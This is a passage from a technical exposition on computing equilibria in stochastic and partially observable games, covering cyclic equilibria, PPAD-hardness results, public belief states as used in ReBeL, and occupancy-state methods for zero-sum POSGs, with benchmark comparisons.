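They propose using the cycle itself as the solution. The players follow the five policies from newest to oldest, then repeat. Scherrer and Lesner used the same method to limit the effect of errors in value iteration, but here the cycle arises without any errors. Each policy is the best choice given the policies that come after it, so the players' cyclic strategies form a Nash equilibrium that depends on a shared clock. Both players do better than in the stationary equilibrium, where each expects 4 in the state they control. In the cycle, Player 1 expects between 5.2 and 6.8 in state 1, depending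 on the phase, and Player 2 expects between 4.3 and 4.7 in state 2.

Zinkevich and colleagues also tested random games with γ = 0.75. In turn-based games with 2 to 5 states, value iteration found a stationary equilibrium or a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of cases. In about half the cases where it found no stationary equilibrium, a deterministic one existed. In 26% of games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three moves per player, none of eight rules for choosing equilibria led to a stationary equilibrium. A rule that maximises the players' total payoff still reached a cycle about 99% of the time.

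### How hard are stationary equilibria?

Every discounted game with finitely many states has a stationary Nash equilibrium, whatever the payoffs, but finding one is hard. The problem is PPAD-complete even for a single matrix game with two payoff tables, as *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and finding one would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

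*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* shows that general-sum games are PPAD-hard to solve approximately even when only one player acts in each state. For some constant ε, this hardness holds for finding stationary strategies that form an ε-Nash equilibrium from every state, even with two players and γ = 1/2. In zero-sum games with the same discount factor, a few sweeps of value iteration give a good approximation.

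*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a simpler proof with an explicit constant. With total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the problem is hard for every ε below about 0.0006, even if each player has at most two moves per state and the players strictly alternate. The proof turns a circuit of logic gates into a game, in which the probability of playing move 1 at a state represents a signal. For a NOT gate, Player 2 controls the input state u and Player 1 controls the output state v. At v, move 0 leads to u, where Player 1 earns a reward whenever Player 2 plays 1, and move 1 leads to a fixed reward. Player 1 prefers move 0 if Player 2 usually plays 1 at u, and move 1 otherwise, so the output is the opposite of the input.

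This gate needs payoffs that don't sum to zero, because Player 2's move at u must reward Player 1 without lowering Player 2's own payoff. Since circuits may contain loops, a stationary equilibrium amounts to a consistent set of signals for the whole circuit, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

Hansen and Nie also proved that the exact problem for two players is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Therefore, a two-player turn-based game with rational data always has a rational stationary equilibrium. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium can be irrational. With four, finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a threshold.

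Letting a device coordinate the players doesn't remove the difficulty. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides in advance whether to follow the device or ignore it, so the conditions are weaker than for a correlated equilibrium. A linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game. But in a turn-based game only one player acts in each state, so the device has nothing to coordinate, and finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium.

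When one player controls all the transitions and both affect the payoffs, a zero-sum Markov game reduces to a linear program. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the same restriction doesn't make the problem easy with general payoffs. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium that holds from every state is still PPAD-complete, for any fixed γ of at least 1/16 and two moves per player.

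### What remains tractable

These results apply to policies that use the same probabilities on every visit to a state. If the policy may also depend on the step number, backward induction works as it does in a zero-sum game, except that we solve each state's tables for a correlated equilibrium and carry back both players' payoffs instead of one value. The choice among equilibria is still arbitrary, but we make it once for each state and step and keep it fixed when we solve earlier steps. In the keep-and-send game, this produces the five-step cycle, counted back from the end.

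In an infinite discounted game, we can stop after enough rounds because discounting makes later payoffs negligible. An approximate equilibrium that depends on the step number is therefore easy to compute, even in games where computing a stationary one is PPAD-hard.

Farina and colleagues point out another way to avoid the problem when one player controls the transitions. If the correlation device may draw a pair of stationary policies before play starts, regret-minimising algorithms find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. The initial draw links the moves in different states, which a stationary device can't do.

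Backward induction finds some equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose two players stay forever in a single state with γ = 3/4, and in each round either player can lose 1 to give the other 3. Giving never helps a player against a stationary opponent, so the only stationary equilibrium is never to give, and both players get 0. If each player gives as long as the other always has, both earn 2 per round, for a discounted total of 8. A player who stops giving gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so this is also an equilibrium. Shapley's conclusion that players don't need memory therefore fails too, and the state has several possible values for each player.

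To find the best equilibrium, we have to track all the payoff pairs that equilibrium play can produce. *Value-Set Iteration* does this for infinite-horizon games, computing optimal correlated equilibria by storing a set of values at each state instead of a single number. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) uses a curve for each state and move, which shows the most one player can get for each amount the other gets. These curves can have too many corners to store, so the algorithm evaluates only the points it needs. It finds a nearly optimal correlated equilibrium of a two-player, turn-based, finite-horizon game in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits of accuracy.

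### Hidden moves

With hidden information, the trouble appears even when payoffs sum to zero. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with sequential rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses first and hides the choice, then Player 2 chooses. The winner gets 1 from the loser, or 2 if either played scissors. The optimal strategy for both players is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2.

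After Player 1's move, the game is in one of three positions, each worth 0 in equilibrium. A Player 1 who looks one step ahead using these values has no reason to mix, but always playing rock loses 1 every time to a Player 2 who plays paper.

The zeros are also correct only when Player 1 plays the equilibrium mixture. If Player 1 picks each move with probability 1/3, Player 2's best reply is rock, and the positions after rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2 to Player 1. Player 2 can't tell the three positions apart and must use the same strategy in all of them, so each position's value depends on how likely Player 1 was to reach the others.

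In a Markov game, each player's simultaneous move is also hidden from the other, but only until the end of the step, so we can put both moves in one table and treat the next state as known. In poker, the cards stay hidden for the whole hand, so the table would have to cover the whole hand.

### Using beliefs as states

When information is hidden, we can restore a shared state by adding the players' beliefs to it. Brown and colleagues describe a card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each move for each possible card, and the referee draws a move from the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Both players can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. These 104 probabilities, together with the public moves, form a public belief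 state. Both players know this state, and it has a unique value. An action in this new game consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and move.

For rock-paper-scissors, the belief state after Player 1's turn is the announced mixture (p_R, p_P, p_S). Player 2 picks the best reply to it, so its value to Player 1 is

V(p_R, p_P, p_S) = min( p_P − 2p_S, 2p_S − p_R, 2p_R − 2p_P )

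where the three terms are Player 1's payoffs when Player 2 plays rock, paper and scissors. The value is −1 for always rock and −1/3 for the uniform mixture, and it reaches its maximum of 0 only at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Looking one step ahead now finds the right mixture.

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, learns the values of belief states by playing against itself and uses them in a search. It beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. As *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) notes, there are uncountably many belief states even when the original game is finite, so a program has to approximate V instead of storing it in a table.

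### Announcing a policy changes the game

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) showed in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the games with and without the referee have the same value but not the same equilibria, although Brown and colleagues call them strategically identical. Once Player 1 has announced (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), every reply earns Player 2 the same, so always playing scissors is part of an equilibrium of the game with announcements. Player 1 has already committed and can't punish Player 2 there, but in the original game Player 1 could respond by always playing rock and win 2 every time, the most anyone can win. Player 2's equilibrium policy can therefore be as exploitable as possible, while Player 1's is safe in this example.

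This can't happen in Shapley's game, where any pair of greedy policies for V* is an equilibrium. To avoid it, Sokota and colleagues add a small bonus for spreading probability over several moves, which makes the equilibrium unique. Player 2 then has only one best reply to the announced mixture, which is Player 2's strategy in the equilibrium of the original game with the same bonus. The smaller the bonus, the closer this equilibrium is to a Nash equilibrium of the game without it.

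### A reduction that keeps the equilibria

Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, take a different approach that needs no bonus. (A POSG is a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which the players don't see the state.) They consider games with a fixed number of steps. At each step, a player chooses a decision rule, which assigns a distribution over moves to everything that player might have observed so far. The past rules of both players determine the occupancy state x, the joint distribution of the hidden state and of what each player has observed. Its value satisfies an equation of Shapley's kind:

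v(x) = max over d₁ of min over d₂ of [ ρ(x,d₁,d₂) + γ v(τ(x,d₁,d₂)) ]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the decision rules, ρ is the expected payoff, and τ gives the next occupancy state.

However, neither player knows the occupancy state x, because it depends on the opponent's rules. So Escudie and colleagues give each player a local state, the set of all occupancy states consistent with that player's own past rules. This set changes only when the player chooses a new rule, whatever the opponent does. Each player plans for the worst x in their set.

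In the rock-paper-scissors game, Player 2's set contains every mixture Player 1 might have used. Always playing scissors is a good reply to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) but loses if Player 1 always plays rock, so Player 2 has to choose (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) too. Escudie and colleagues prove that the reduced game has the same value and equilibria as the original.

To compute v approximately, they use point-based value iteration, which applies the Bellman update only at a sample of occupancy states. The values at other states follow from the continuity of v. For long games, the exploitability of the resulting policy is at most about

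4mδ/(1−γ)²

where m is the largest payoff and δ is the largest distance from any reachable distribution to the nearest sampled one. At γ = 0.9, with payoffs up to 1, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 takes δ = 0.00025. So fine a sample is rarely feasible. If each player has two moves and two possible observations per step, there are about a million possible records per player after ten steps, and x is a distribution over pairs of them.

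Escudie and colleagues tested three versions on eight small benchmark games and compared them with HSVI, an earlier value-iteration method, and CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm used for poker. The table gives the exploitability of the policies found within two hours, using the version that performed best overall.

| Game | Steps | Point-based value iteration | HSVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
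| Recycling | 4 | 0.00 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | 0.00 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Matching Pennies | 7 | 0.04 | out of time | 0.06 |
| Recycling | 7 | 0.02 | out of time | out of memory |
| Pursuit-Evasion (2×2) | 4 | 1.00 | out of time | out of memory |

In the last game, the other two versions had exploitabilities of 37 and 48, so results can depend heavily on the details of the algorithm. With ten steps, computing the exploitability of the point-based policies took too long, so the tests don't show how good they were. The faster versions also discard some sample points and some of the functions that represent v, and when both are discarded, the formal guarantee may no longer hold.

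The same group has since replaced the sample of occupancy states with policy iteration. In *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026), each player keeps one policy and computes the payoff that policy guarantees against a best-responding opponent, as in Hoffman and Karp's method. A linear program then finds a better decision rule at the occupancy states that current play reaches, and the player moves the policy part of the way towards it. Small random deviations keep play from missing parts of the game.

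In a 100-step version of Mabc, a benchmark adapted from a cooperative communication problem, the new method reached an exploitability of 0.03 in about a fifth of the time that CFR+ took to reach 0.2. Point-based value iteration ran out of time. In the 100-step Recycling game, the new method's exploitability was 0.68, compared with 2 for CFR+, but this is still large because the game's value is only about 4.9. Point-based value iteration remained better on some shorter games, such as the ten-step Adversarial Tiger, where its exploitability was 0.18, compared with 0.24 for the new method.
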